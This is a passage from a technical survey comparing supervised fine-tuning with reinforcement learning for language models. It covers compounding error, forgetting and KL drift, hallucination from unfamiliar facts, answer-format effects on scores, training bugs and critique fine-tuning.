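$$J(\pi^*)-J(\hat\pi)\;\le\;8R\,\frac{\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

Here *J* is expected reward, π\* is the expert, π̂ is the trained model, and |Π| is the number of policies the model could have learned. The length *H* does not appear in the formula. The 13% calculation is still correct, but it treats the 1% error rate as fixed. A model with that error rate departs from the expert in 87% of its 200-step responses. The theorem implies that more demonstrations would reduce this figure, and that the speed of the reduction does not depend on length.

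The theorem requires that the model can represent the expert exactly and that it uses the same parameters at every step, as language models do. Without shared parameters, log |Π| grows with *H*. The total reward must also stay bounded as responses get longer, which holds when only the final answer counts. If the expert's responses vary, as they do when someone samples them from a teacher model, the error may fall only as 1/√n. Cutting the error to a tenth then takes 100 times as many demonstrations, instead of ten times as many with a consistent expert.

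Foster and colleagues also proved that, without further assumptions, no method can improve on this dependence on length, even one that asks the expert what to do after each of the model's own mistakes. In their experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, longer tasks did not make imitation worse. Their results for language generation were less clear, and they warn that the theory may leave out practical problems, such as a model that cannot represent the expert's behavior.

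Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025) studied that case in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*. They found that the ratio of the trained model's error to that of the best model its architecture allows can grow in proportion to response length. No next-token objective can avoid this growth, although some other learning procedure could in principle. The result probably applies to a small student that copies long solutions from a much stronger teacher, so compounding error is a more serious worry for such a student than for one close to its teacher.

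### One solution among many

Most maths problems have several valid solutions, and an SFT example usually contains one. As a made-up example, suppose a model solves a quadratic equation by factoring with probability 0.3, by the quadratic formula with probability 0.5, and wrongly with probability 0.2. The annotated solution uses factoring. If the three responses are treated as three options in a single softmax, the pushes on their logits are:

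| Response | Probability | Push under NLL | Average push under RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factoring (annotated) | 0.3 | +0.70 | +0.06 |
| Quadratic formula | 0.5 | −0.50 | +0.10 |
| Wrong solution | 0.2 | −0.20 | −0.16 |

NLL pushes down each unannotated response in proportion to its probability, so it pushes down the model's preferred correct method, the quadratic formula, the most. RL rewards both correct methods and pushes down only the wrong one. Multiplying the NLL update by the probability of the annotated response, as DFT does at the token level, shrinks all three pushes by the same factor, so the quadratic formula is still pushed down the most.

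A single demonstration cannot correct this, because it shows that one answer is correct but gives no information about the others, as *PAC Learning with Multiple Correct Answers* (2026) points out. *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations* (2025) proves that methods based on maximum likelihood can fail in this setting. The paper's alternative assumes only that the rule for which answers are correct comes from a limited set of rules. Maximum likelihood needs a stronger assumption, that the annotator's choice among correct answers is itself simple enough to learn. The weaker assumption is more natural for mathematics, because checking a solution is often easier than predicting which solution a particular person would write.

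More varied data can help without changing the loss function. Yu and colleagues describe GFT, a method that pairs each problem with solutions from experts, teachers and the model itself to reduce what they call single-path dependency.

### Copying the form of the responses

Practical instructions also have many valid versions. *How2Everything* (Chang, Lo and colleagues, 2026) extracted 351,162 step-by-step procedures from web pages and fine-tuned six models on 100,000 of them. In its test, the model receives a goal, a list of resources and a required number of steps. A judge model then checks the resulting procedure for any flaw that would prevent it from achieving the goal. The judge agreed with the majority of human annotators in 80.5% of cases.

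| Model | Score before SFT | Score after | Tokens before | Tokens after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, base | 32.00 | 33.11 | 99.6 | 90.8 |
| Qwen3-4B, instruction-tuned | 29.70 | 28.47 | 89.6 | 84.8 |
| Qwen3-8B, base | 35.54 | 35.20 | 112.2 | 88.2 |
| Qwen3-8B, instruction-tuned | 35.34 | 32.45 | 99.2 | 83.7 |
| OLMo-3-7B, base | 24.91 | 26.13 | 96.7 | 88.1 |
| OLMo-3-7B, instruction-tuned | 30.23 | 22.07 | 101.6 | 74.3 |

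SFT barely changed the base models' scores but lowered the score of every instruction-tuned model. Chang and colleagues suggest that the objective is the cause, since SFT trains a model to imitate one reference per goal, while any procedure that works counts as correct on the test. RL with the judge's verdict as the reward raised the scores of similar models by more than ten points.

The outputs also became shorter, which may explain much of the largest loss. For the instruction-tuned OLMo model, each extra percentage point of answer length relative to the reference was associated with 1.2% higher odds of success. After training, its answers shrank by about 28% of the average reference length. If the same association held, this would lower the score from 30.2 to about 24. Part of this effect may come from a judge's preference for longer text, but shorter answers can also be worse because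 they omit needed information, such as the cooking time in a recipe. Imitating the length of the training responses cannot fully explain the shortening, since the trained models wrote less than the 97-token average of the test references, which come from the same collection as the training data.

Shi, Kou and Zhou (2026), in *InstructReplay*, found a much larger effect. They taught new facts to three instruction-tuned models of 3 to 4 billion parameters, using 9,600 question-and-answer pairs from either engineering documents or recent biomedical articles. The training answers averaged about 30 tokens, while the models' usual answers to general instructions averaged about 340. After one pass through the data, the average changes over the six combinations of model and subject were:

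| Test | Change in accuracy (points) | Median words before | Median words after |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | −44.9 | 190 | 20 |
| MATH-500 | −28.0 | 242 | 42 |
| BIG-Bench Hard (varied reasoning) | −36.0 | 122 | 54 |
| HumanEval+ (coding) | −30.5 | 46 | 23 |
| MMLU | −0.4 | – | – |

One IFEval prompt asks for a letter, entirely in lowercase, that urges a friend to vote. Before training, SmolLM3-3B wrote a 155-word letter in lowercase. After training on the biomedical facts, it answered only "Please go and vote in the upcoming election.", which breaks the lowercase rule with its first letter. Its accuracy across all of IFEval fell from 71% to 9%, while its accuracy on the new biomedical questions rose by 21 percentage points.

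Accuracy fell by at least 55 points on instructions that require a particular structure or content, such as a set opening or ending, compared with 11 points on length instructions, such as word limits. On BIG-Bench Hard, the share of answers that the scoring program could not read rose from 6% to 45%. A model that omits its chain of thought or the expected answer line can fail a question it would otherwise have solved.

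The small change on MMLU supports this reading. Shi and colleagues scored that test by comparing the probabilities of the answer options, so the models did not have to write anything. The models kept most of their knowledge but no longer responded the way they had before. MMLU mainly tests knowledge, so the result does not show how much reasoning ability survived. These losses came from training on very short factual answers, and they may not be typical of training on maths solutions, which are much longer.

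DFT taught the model fewer new facts than ordinary SFT. It raised the score on the new questions by 2.9 points, compared with 15.2 for SFT, and lowered scores on the general tests slightly more. This fits earlier experiments, in which DFT was slow to teach new facts.

### Facts the model does not know

Training on a correct answer can also do harm if the answer states a fact the model has never learned. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, found that models learn unknown facts more slowly than familiar ones, and that learning the unknown facts leads them to make more false statements about other things.

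Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) reproduced the effect and investigated its cause in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*. They asked Qwen2.5-1.5B each question with several prompts to separate the facts it always got right from those it never did. They then trained it on 8,000 facts of each kind and tested it on other facts it had known before training. In the first one or two passes through the training data, the model learned the question-and-answer format and reached 93% accuracy on these held-out facts. Its accuracy on them then dropped by about 15 points as it learned the unknown facts.

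With the unknown facts removed from the training set, accuracy on the held-out facts stayed high and ended at about 96%, so the new facts caused the loss, not fine-tuning itself. When only the attention layers were updated, the model still learned the format but almost none of the new facts, and its accuracy on the held-out facts was 93%.

Kaplan and colleagues trained a model on invented facts and found that the harm depended on the names in them. When the model learned that a fictional city called "Bergadena" is in Greece, it began to make errors about real cities such as Milan. When the invented places had random codes for names, the model forgot almost nothing, even with a million new facts. This points to interference between facts with similar internal representations and makes a shortage of capacity an unlikely cause. It also counts against the long-standing explanation that SFT teaches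 a model to answer every question, whether or not it knows the answer. If that were the cause, unknown facts should do similar harm whatever names they contain.

The older explanation could still account for some kinds of false statements that the experiment did not test. Kaplan and colleagues count an answer as a hallucination only if the model answered the question correctly before training, so they do not measure invented answers to questions the model could never answer.

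The effect was smaller with ordinary instruction data. After training on 15,000 examples from Alpaca, a general instruction dataset, the model's factual accuracy was 7.4 points below the highest value in the experiment but only 2.6 points below where it started. For reasoning data, the risk probably depends on how many unfamiliar facts the solutions contain, and school algebra solutions may contain very few.

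### Drift from the starting model

Forgetting reaches beyond facts. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, argue that the loss of old abilities depends on how far training moves the model's responses from those of the starting model. They measure the distance with KL divergence, which compares two probability distributions *p* and *q*:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_y p(y)\,\log\frac{p(y)}{q(y)}$$

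The divergence is zero when the distributions are identical, and it becomes large when *q* gives little probability to responses that are common under *p*. Suppose a model starts by splitting its responses equally between two solution methods. If training shifts the split to 90:10, the divergence is 0.51, and at 99:1 it is 1.61. Swapping *p* and *q* generally gives a different value. Shenfeld and colleagues take the starting model as *p* and the fine-tuned model as *q*, and they average over prompts from the new task. The measure is practical because computing it requires no data from the old tasks.

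Researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on maths, chemistry questions and tool use, using both SFT and RL. DeepSeek-R1 wrote the SFT solutions for the maths problems, and the researchers kept one solution with a correct final answer for each problem. They trained dozens of models with different settings and compared the best trade-offs between performance on the new task and on six older tests, including IFEval and MMLU. SFT improved performance on the new task but substantially lowered scores on the older tests, most of all when the new task was maths, while RL left those scores almost unchanged. Larger Qwen models, with 7 and 14 billion parameters, showed the same trade-off under SFT on the chemistry task.

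To test the explanation in detail, they took a small image-recognition network trained to recognise clothing and taught it to decide whether a handwritten digit is odd or even. The network could answer with any digit of the right parity, so many different responses were equally correct. One SFT dataset labelled every even digit 0 and every odd digit 1. Across about 500 runs per method, KL divergence on the digit task explained 96% of the variation in forgetting (R² = 0.96), with SFT and RL on the same curve. Measures of how much the network's weights had changed explained at most 58%. For the language models, KL divergence explained 71%.

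To separate the effect of the training labels from that of the algorithm, the researchers also constructed digit labels that were always correct but stayed as close as possible to the network's original answers. SFT on these labels caused less forgetting than RL did. SFT on the outputs of an RL-trained network also matched RL's trade-off. The choice of correct answers therefore mattered more than the training algorithm.

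The quadratic example shows why a model's own correct answers are close to it. The starting model had probabilities of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2 for factoring, the formula and a wrong solution. Removing the wrong solution and rescaling the rest changes these to 0.375, 0.625 and 0. The KL divergence of this distribution from the original is 0.22. A model that always uses factoring is equally accurate, but its divergence is 1.20. Shenfeld and colleagues proved that discarding wrong samples always gives the closest fully correct distribution, and that under idealised conditions RL converges to the closest one the model can represent.

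Their theorem, however, takes the fine-tuned model as *p*, while their best predictor of forgetting takes the starting model as *p*. In the digit experiment the two directions predicted forgetting almost equally well (R² of 0.93 and 0.96), so the mismatch may not matter much. They also say they do not know why a larger divergence on the new task disrupts older abilities, or whether the relationship holds for the largest models.

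A penalty on KL divergence does not always prevent forgetting. Shi and colleagues added one at each token of the short domain answers, and IFEval scores still fell by 43 points. *RL's Razor* averages the divergence over responses the starting model would write, whereas this penalty applied only to text in the annotators' terse style. In experiments by Kaplan and colleagues, where the training questions and the test had the same form, a similar penalty cut the loss of known facts from 15 points to 2. Both results are consistent with a penalty that mainly protects behaviour in contexts like those where it applies, though the two penalties also differed in strength.

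### Bringing the text closer to the model

If distance from the model is the problem, one remedy is to have the model write its own training text. In rejection sampling, the model attempts each problem several times, a program discards the wrong answers, and SFT uses the rest. Shenfeld and colleagues tested a version that draws fresh samples as the model changes. On the chemistry task, it caused about as little forgetting as GRPO. SimPO, a contrastive method that also trains on wrong responses but takes all its text from other sources, caused about as much forgetting as ordinary SFT. Training on the model's own fresh samples was therefore enough to reduce forgetting, even without wrong answers.

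Rejection sampling produces no training data for a problem the model never solves. The model can instead rewrite a reference solution in its own words. This gives it a solution it did not find, in text that is still familiar to it. Yu and colleagues report that reasoning paraphrased by a language model can be better training data than manually constructed reasoning, even when the paraphrases contain errors.

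*Rationale-Guided Policy Optimization* (Phan, Hegde and colleagues, 2026) combines rewriting with RL. If every attempt at a problem fails, the next prompt for that problem includes the first part of the reference solution as a hint, and the model writes a complete solution of its own. The hint gets longer after each round of failures and shorter after a success. The method keeps a guided solution only if it earns a higher reward than all the unguided attempts. It then applies the SFT loss to that solution with the hint removed from the prompt, because leaving the hint in would teach the model to depend on it.

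If an unguided attempt succeeds 1% of the time and a guided one 20%, sixteen unguided attempts have a 15% chance of producing at least one correct solution. Eight unguided and eight guided attempts together have an 85% chance. Phan and colleagues report better results than RL alone on both text and image reasoning.

Rollout-adaptive SFT weights the expert's solution according to how well the current model can solve the problem. *RASFT* (Miao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) estimates this by sampling several solutions from the model and measuring the share that are correct. The expert's solution gets a large weight when few are correct, but as the share rises, its weight falls and the model's own correct solutions supply more of the training. RASFT also weights tokens by their probability, as DFT does, and limits drift from the starting model.

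They trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on 10,000 problems and averaged accuracy over six maths tests:

| Method | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Before training | 10.65 |
| SFT | 13.48 |
| DFT | 24.19 |
| RASFT without rollouts | 25.05 |
| RASFT | 27.72 |

The model's own solutions add 2.7 points, so most of the gain over SFT comes from other parts of the method. On the 7B model, RASFT led DFT by only 0.3 points. Miao and colleagues sampled answers at temperature 1.0, so sharper probabilities may again explain some of the improvement over SFT.

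On-policy distillation uses a teacher in a different way. The student writes the response, and the teacher supplies its own next-token probabilities at every position. In the form set out in *Why On-Policy Distillation Sometimes Fails* (2026), training minimises

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\!\left[\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\,\big\|\,\pi_{\text{teacher}}(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\big)\right]$$

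The student thus gets guidance on what to write after its own mistakes, which ordinary SFT lacks. It also gets a comparison at every token, whereas RL gives one reward for the whole response. To save computation, the paper's version compares only the student's 16 most likely tokens at each position, so the loss there doesn't cover the right token if it ranks 17th or lower.

SFT on a teacher's samples and on-policy distillation differ in the direction of the KL divergence as well as in who wrote the text, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of who wrote it. SFT approximately minimises KL(teacher ‖ student), while on-policy distillation minimises KL(student ‖ teacher). *Decoupling KL and Trajectories* (2026) separates the two choices, which gives four possible objectives, and notes that researchers have rarely studied the two that combine one choice from each method.

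A model can also act as its own teacher. In the method known as SDFT, which *Self-Distillation for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes, the teacher is the current model with a demonstration added to its prompt, and the student is the same model without it. Shi and colleagues compared SDFT with rewriting, in which the starting model rephrased the reference answers before training began. Their own method, InstructReplay, keeps the original answers but adds a second set of examples. The starting model answers 9,600 general instructions once, and a KL penalty then keeps the model's predictions on those answers close to the original ones. The results are averages over the six combinations of model and subject:

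| Method | Gain on new facts (points) | Average loss on five general tests (points) |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 15.2 | 28.1 |
| Rewriting by the starting model | 12.7 | 11.5 |
| SDFT | 8.5 | 14.2 |
| InstructReplay | 15.5 | 2.4 |

Rewriting more than halved the general losses and SDFT roughly halved them, but SDFT learned little more than half as many facts as SFT. SDFT forgot more than rewriting did even though it is more fully on-policy, since its student keeps generating new responses during training, so closeness to the model is not the only thing that matters. InstructReplay had the best balance, but it used twice as many examples in each training step.

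Shi and colleagues also tested directly whether it matters who wrote the answers. They trained on the same general instructions with the ordinary token loss, using either the starting model's own answers or the ones supplied with the dataset. Scores on the general tests fell by an average of 3.1 points with the model's own answers and 7.5 with the dataset's. About one point of that gap comes from SmolLM3's large drops on MMLU. The models were small and the training short, but the prompts and the training loss were the same, so most of the difference must come from the answers.

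## Supervised fine-tuning against reinforcement learning on new tasks

Many researchers believe that RL transfers better than SFT to tasks that differ from the training examples. The best-known evidence comes from *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025). In later experiments, much of the gap came from the SFT data and the way researchers scored the answers. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) adds that many comparisons did not separate the effects of optimization, data and starting model.

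### Changing the rules after training

Chu and colleagues chose two tasks whose rules they could change while the underlying skill stayed the same. In GeneralPoints, a card game, the model receives four playing cards and must combine their values, using each once, into a formula that equals 24. The jack, queen and king all counted as 10 during training. In the test they counted as 11, 12 and 13, and every hand contained at least one of them. In V-IRL, a navigation task, the model follows written directions through city streets. Its actions were compass directions such as "north" during training and relative directions such as "left" in the test. The prompt always stated the current rule.

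Llama-3.2-Vision-11B received an initial round of SFT, then either more SFT or RL, with equal compute for both. The table shows success rates under the changed rules. For navigation, the success rate is the percentage of single steps that were correct.

| Task | After initial SFT | After more SFT | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card game, text | 11.5 | 3.4 | 15.0 |
| Card game, images | 11.2 | 5.6 | 14.2 |
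| Navigation, text | 80.8 | 1.3 | 91.8 |
| Navigation, images | 35.7 | 2.5 | 45.0 |

Changes in appearance gave the same pattern. When the model trained on black suits and the test used red ones, RL raised the success rate from 23.6% to 41.2%, and more SFT lowered it to 13.7%.

The initial checkpoint already chose 80.8% of the text navigation steps correctly under a rule it had not been trained on. Further SFT on the same narrow data lowered that accuracy. *RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT* (2025) tracked models during SFT and found that they learned the answer format early, while their performance on changed tasks peaked and then declined. RL recovered part of the loss but generally did not beat the best earlier SFT checkpoint. Comparing RL with the final SFT checkpoint therefore exaggerates its advantage, although a researcher needs examples of the changed task to know when to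 stop SFT.

RL also depended on SFT. Without an initial round of SFT, every RL run on the text card game failed. The base model wrote long, unstructured responses that earned no useful reward, such as the start of a Python program to search for the formula. RL also failed after too much SFT. It could not restore a navigation model whose accuracy under the new rule had already fallen below 1%. In one failure, the directions said to turn right to face northwest and only relative actions were allowed, but the model answered "northwest", the old name for the correct direction.

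The two methods also gave the model different kinds of practice. In the card game, the RL model could try up to five times in both training and testing, with feedback after each failure, while each SFT example contained a single perfect answer. RL's gain on the text version was only 0.48 points when the model had one attempt, compared with 5.99 points with ten. Chu and colleagues tried SFT on examples that included errors and feedback, saw the same decline, and concluded that the cause was SFT itself and not its data. But these examples added variety only to the attempts, and the rule in the prompt stayed fixed.

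### Varied prompts and written reasoning

If the rule in the prompt never changes during training, a model can produce every annotated response without using it. Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, tested this explanation on the card game and on Sokoban, a grid puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. They trained Qwen2.5-7B to answer with "up", "down", "left" and "right", then told it to use the numbers 1 to 4 instead. The model solved 98% of puzzles under the original rule and none under the new one.

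They then built a "fake" test in which the instructions specified numbers but only the old words were accepted. The model solved 93% of these puzzles, so it could still play Sokoban but was not following the instruction. Llama-3.1-8B did the same in the card game, scoring 68% on the fake test and 71% under the original rule. But Qwen scored 1% on the fake test in that game, so its errors there need another explanation.

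Lin and colleagues made two changes to the training data. In the varied prompts, four random words replaced the direction names in each Sokoban example, and the value of the face cards changed from one card example to another. The other change was to add a chain of thought to the target response. The results for Qwen2.5-7B, in percent, were:

| Training | Sokoban, original rule | Sokoban, numbered directions | Sokoban, larger grid and two boxes | Cards, face cards worth 5 | Cards, face cards worth 11–13 | Five cards |
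|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, answers only | 98 | 0 | 19 | 23 | 6 | 0 |
| SFT, answers only, varied prompts | 91 | 89 | 9 | 71 | 7 | 1 |
| SFT, chain of thought | 100 | 80 | 28 | 90 | 86 | 26 |
| SFT, chain of thought, varied prompts | 100 | 98 | 40 | 93 | 89 | 29 |
| RL after brief SFT | 90 | 69 | 10 | 80 | 80 | 22 |

Varied prompts almost completely fixed the problem with renamed actions in Sokoban. They raised accuracy only from 6% to 7% on the card rule that Chu and colleagues had tested, where face cards count as 11, 12 and 13. That rule requires arithmetic with numbers larger than any card value in the training data, and training on written reasoning raised accuracy to 86% even with a fixed prompt. The fixed template therefore explains the Sokoban failure well, while the card game failure is due more to training on bare formulas.

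The comparison with RL is less reliable. On Sokoban, the RL version of Llama solved 43% of puzzles under the original rule, against 99% for SFT with reasoning, so RL had not learned the task and its poor transfer is weak evidence of how well RL transfers. On the five-card game, the RL version of Llama scored 37% and the best SFT version 23%. For every method, Lin and colleagues also reported the checkpoint with the best average over the tests, including those with changed rules, which hides any decline later in training.

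The chains of thought in the SFT data also came from a model trained with RL. The researchers sampled 16 responses per prompt from Qwen3-8B after RL on each task and kept the correct ones.

### Matching the number of rollouts

In a typical comparison, RL also uses more data than SFT, with eight sampled rollouts for each prompt instead of one annotated response. Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) corrected for this in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on about 17,000 maths problems and tested it on five maths tests and twelve others covering science, planning, common sense and Chinese-language exams. RL raised the average score on the twelve other tests from 33.8 to 43.8.

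The SFT responses came from two sources: Qwen3-14B, a stronger teacher, and the RL-trained version of Qwen2.5-7B itself. With one correct response per prompt, SFT roughly matched RL at maths but trailed it on the other tests. Hou and colleagues then matched the SFT data to the RL run in three ways:

| Quantity matched to RL | SFT examples | Result on the twelve other tests |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts that RL solved at least once | about 10,000 | better than one response for every prompt |
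| Correct rollouts for each prompt | about 39,000 | slightly below RL |
| All rollouts, correct or not | about 138,000 | level with RL |

The smallest dataset beat a larger one because it left out problems that the model never solved during RL. Lu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?*, found a similar effect in models that process images. RL in effect skips examples on which every rollout fails, whereas SFT trains on them. When the researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B only on images that it had misclassified in all eight attempts, accuracy rose by 7.1 points on ordinary photographs but fell by 14.1 on artistic pictures of the same kinds of object. Training on examples that the model sometimes got right raised accuracy by 7.3 points on the photographs and 1.4 on the artistic pictures. SFT without the hard examples transferred better than RL.

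In the largest dataset, about 98,600 of the 138,000 responses end in a wrong answer, and SFT makes those responses more likely. Yet they did no visible harm. When Hou and colleagues replaced about 10,000 of them with new correct responses, the average went from 43.7 to 43.4. Qwen3-32B judged the intermediate steps correct or mostly correct in 91% of a sample of the wrong responses, which may be why these responses are still useful.

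More training steps cannot explain the gain from more data. Three passes over the 39,000 correct responses, or repeated passes over smaller samples of all the rollouts, used about as much compute but gave lower scores. Hou and colleagues attribute the difference to the variety of solution methods, which a language model sorted into 138 types. Of these, 101 appeared at least 100 times in the dataset with one RL-written response per problem, and 132 did in the dataset with eight. More types will reach 100 appearances in a larger dataset even if the mix of methods is the same, so the count is weak evidence by itself.

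They also trained a model on responses that used only the common methods. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU knowledge test, this model used rare methods 455 times, 40 of them in correct answers. The ordinary SFT model used them 550 times, 108 of them in correct answers. The training data therefore affects which methods a model tries, but it is less certain whether the rare methods cause the higher scores. A proof for a one-layer transformer is consistent with their account. It shows that RL spreads probability evenly over the correct methods, while SFT transfers only those that are common enough in its data. The proof assumes that pretraining has already linked each method to its answer.

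The source of the responses mattered as much as their number:

| Training of Qwen2.5-7B | Examples | Average on the twelve other tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 33.8 |
| RL | – | 43.8 |
| SFT, teacher's responses | 15,607 | 34.9 |
| SFT, RL-trained model's responses | 14,512 | 38.7 |
| SFT, 70% RL-trained model and 30% teacher | about 15,000 | 40.1 |
| SFT, teacher's responses | about 138,000 | 36.7 |
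| SFT, RL-trained model's responses | about 138,000 | 43.7 |
| SFT, 90% RL-trained model and 10% teacher | about 138,000 | 44.4 |

Hou and colleagues conclude that SFT with the 90/10 mixture generalizes better than RL, but the difference is 0.6 points and each score has a standard error of about 0.4, which does not include variation between training runs. On Qwen3-8B-Base, the best mixture was 50/50, which scored 42.6, compared with 42.5 for RL. Both results support a tie between SFT and RL. The best proportion evidently depends on the model and the amount of data.

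### Answers that the scoring program cannot read

MMLU-Pro questions have up to ten options, so guessing earns about 10%. After SFT on one teacher response per prompt, Qwen2.5-7B scored 1.1%. Lack of knowledge alone cannot explain a score that far below chance, so the scoring program probably could not find an answer, because the model put it in the wrong form or ran out of space before giving one. The model's score on MMLU-Pro+, a modified version of the same test, was similarly low at 0.8%. After RL, the model scored 45.7% on MMLU-Pro and 31.8% on MMLU-Pro+.

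These two tests supply about 70% of the gap between RL and SFT on teacher responses. Without them, the averages over the other ten tests are:

| Training, one response per prompt for SFT | All twelve tests | Without the two MMLU-Pro tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 33.8 | 37.5 |
| RL | 43.8 | 44.7 |
| SFT, teacher's responses | 34.9 | 41.7 |
| SFT, RL-trained model's responses | 38.7 | 43.2 |
| SFT, 70/30 mixture | 40.1 | 44.5 |

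On these ten tests, the 70/30 mixture already matches RL without extra rollouts. The larger dataset's benefit may also come partly from format. Going from 14,512 to 138,000 responses by the RL-trained model added 5.0 points to the twelve-test average, and raising the two MMLU-Pro scores alone to RL's level would add 3.7.

Some of RL's gain probably also came from learning to give answers in a readable form, since Qwen2.5-7B scored 9.2% on MMLU-Pro before training, no better than guessing, and 45.7% after. *Same Answer, New Box* (2026) measured this effect by applying one fixed answer-reading program to the outputs of models before and after RL. With the usual programs, RL appeared to raise accuracy on MMLU, MMLU-Pro and ARC-Challenge (a set of school science questions) by 22.5 points on average. With the fixed program, the gain was 4.0 points, so 82% of the apparent gain came from format.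 The study could not establish whether other kinds of test have the same problem.

Formatting errors can also look like forgetting. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) used SFT to make models reason in Greek. With one training recipe, 12% of responses lacked the requested answer line; with another, 33% to 40% did. When the researchers asked the same questions in a format that restricted the possible answers, an apparent loss of ability became a gain of 1.7 points.

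RL-trained models can also perform poorly on new tasks. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) describes a model trained with SFT and then RL on mostly mathematical data. The model often reached the correct answer in its reasoning but then put an unrelated number between the answer tags. It scored 43.8% on tests outside its training domain, while comparable models scored above 50%. Prompting it to be careful about the answer tags recovered most of the lost accuracy.

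A model that gives unreadable answers has still failed in practice, especially if the prompt asked for a particular layout. But this is a failure to follow instructions and should not count as a loss of reasoning ability. A clearer prompt or a few training examples may fix it.

### Bugs that weakened SFT

Some published comparisons also used SFT baselines that were unintentionally weak. Limozin, Durech and colleagues (2026), in *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning*, found two bugs in common training software. Training programs often save memory by splitting each batch into pieces and adding up their gradients before updating the model. One bug, which dates from September 2024, caused some configurations of the DeepSpeed library to pass only the first piece's gradient to the optimizer, so the rest of the batch had no effect.

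The other bug was averaging the loss within each piece and then averaging the results. If one piece has 100 response tokens and another has 900, each token in the short piece counts nine times as much as each token in the long one, when they should count equally.

Limozin and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on about 46,000 problems with solutions by DeepSeek-R1. The model's average score on five maths tests and MMLU-Pro was 48.3 with both bugs, 53.4 after they fixed the optimizer and 54.0 after they fixed both. Poor settings lowered the score about as much as the bugs did. The model scored 53.8 with better settings and 48.3 with the SFT settings from one published comparison, which included a learning rate ten times lower.

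The bugs had distorted the evidence for "mixed-policy" methods, which combine SFT and RL in one stage of training. Several papers had reported that such methods beat SFT followed by RL. The combined methods ran on software without the optimizer bug, while the SFT baselines did not. With the corrected software, the averages on maths tests were:

| Model | SFT | SFT, then RL | Best published mixed-policy method |
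|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 52.2 | 57.0 | 53.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 33.9 | 43.7 | 21.5 |

SFT mattered most for Llama, which had less mathematics in its pretraining data. After SFT, about 60% of Llama's rollouts earned a reward at the start of RL, whereas the mixed-policy methods started near zero and improved slowly.

The bugs do not undermine the tie that Hou and colleagues found. The optimizer bug does not affect their DeepSpeed configuration. They did use Llama-Factory, which still had the averaging bug in April 2026, so their SFT scores may be slightly too low.

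### What RL still contributes

Matching the number of rollouts did not close the gap between SFT and RL. With 138,000 teacher responses, SFT on Qwen2.5-7B remained 7.1 points behind RL, and it caught up only when trained on responses from the RL-trained model. On Qwen3-8B-Base, the gap with teacher data was 2.8 points. SFT can therefore transfer what a model learned through RL, but this requires an RL run first, then more sampling and training. The compute match covers the gradient updates but not the earlier RL run.

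The result is still evidence against the idea that the NLL loss can only produce memorization, because the same loss gave poor transfer with one set of responses and good transfer with another. Similarly, SFT on an RL-trained network's outputs matched RL in the digit experiment by Shenfeld and colleagues. A further test would be SFT on correct responses from the original model, before any RL. If that also matched RL, the benefit would come from training on familiar text. If it fell short, RL would have contributed solutions or habits that the original model rarely produced.

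RL also improves models already trained with well-implemented SFT. In the corrected experiments by Limozin and colleagues, it raised the average on three tests outside mathematics from 52.4 to 59.9. About 70% of that gain came from GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options each, where the score rose from 24.6 to 40.6. The SFT score is about what guessing would give, so better formatting could again account for some of the rise. One mixed-policy method averaged higher than RL after SFT on these three tests, at 62.5.

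Evidence from programming does not depend on reading a final answer. *The Generalization Spectrum* (2026) trained models on Python problems, then tested them on the same problems in another programming language. After SFT, 17.6% of the programs failed to compile, compared with 5.5% after RL. When the problems were instead rewritten with a new story, the RL models kept most of their improvement in choosing the right algorithm, while the SFT models fell back almost to the level of the base model. The SFT models had learned from reference solutions and the RL models from their own attempts, so RL's advantage here, too, may come partly from the training text rather than the training algorithm.

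## Training a model to write critiques

Critique fine-tuning (CFT) uses the standard SFT loss, but the input is a question with an answer that may be wrong, and the target is a critique of that answer. In *Critique Fine-Tuning*, Wang and colleagues found that 50,000 such examples raised maths scores more than SFT on the same number of answers. They argue that writing critiques teaches deeper analysis than imitation does. Their scores support the method for the models they tested, but much of the evidence also fits several other explanations for the improvement.

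### The critique as target

For a question *x*, a noisy response *y* and a critique *c*, training maximises log P(c | x, y). Written token by token, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CFT}}(\theta) = -\sum_{t}\log \pi_\theta(c_t \mid x, y, c_{<t})$$

The question and response serve only as context, so training does not make a wrong response more likely, whereas SFT on that response would.

One question in the data asks how mitosis, a form of cell division, helps to maintain life. The response correctly lists growth, tissue repair and cell replacement, but adds that mitosis produces eggs and sperm. GPT-4o's critique accepts the rest, explains that eggs and sperm come from a different process, meiosis, and concludes that the answer is wrong. The model is trained to write this critique. At test time, it receives only a question and an instruction to reason step by step, and it answers directly.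 CFT does not train it to answer questions, because every training target is a critique.

Wang and colleagues took their questions and responses from WebInstruct, which is about 65% mathematics, with the rest covering subjects such as business, physics and chemistry. They compared CFT with SFT on the original, verified and GPT-4o answers described earlier. Each run made one pass through 50,000 examples in batches of 512, or about 98 updates.

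### Results on three base models

The table gives average accuracy on MATH, Minerva Math, GSM8K, OlympiadBench, AIME24 and AMC23.

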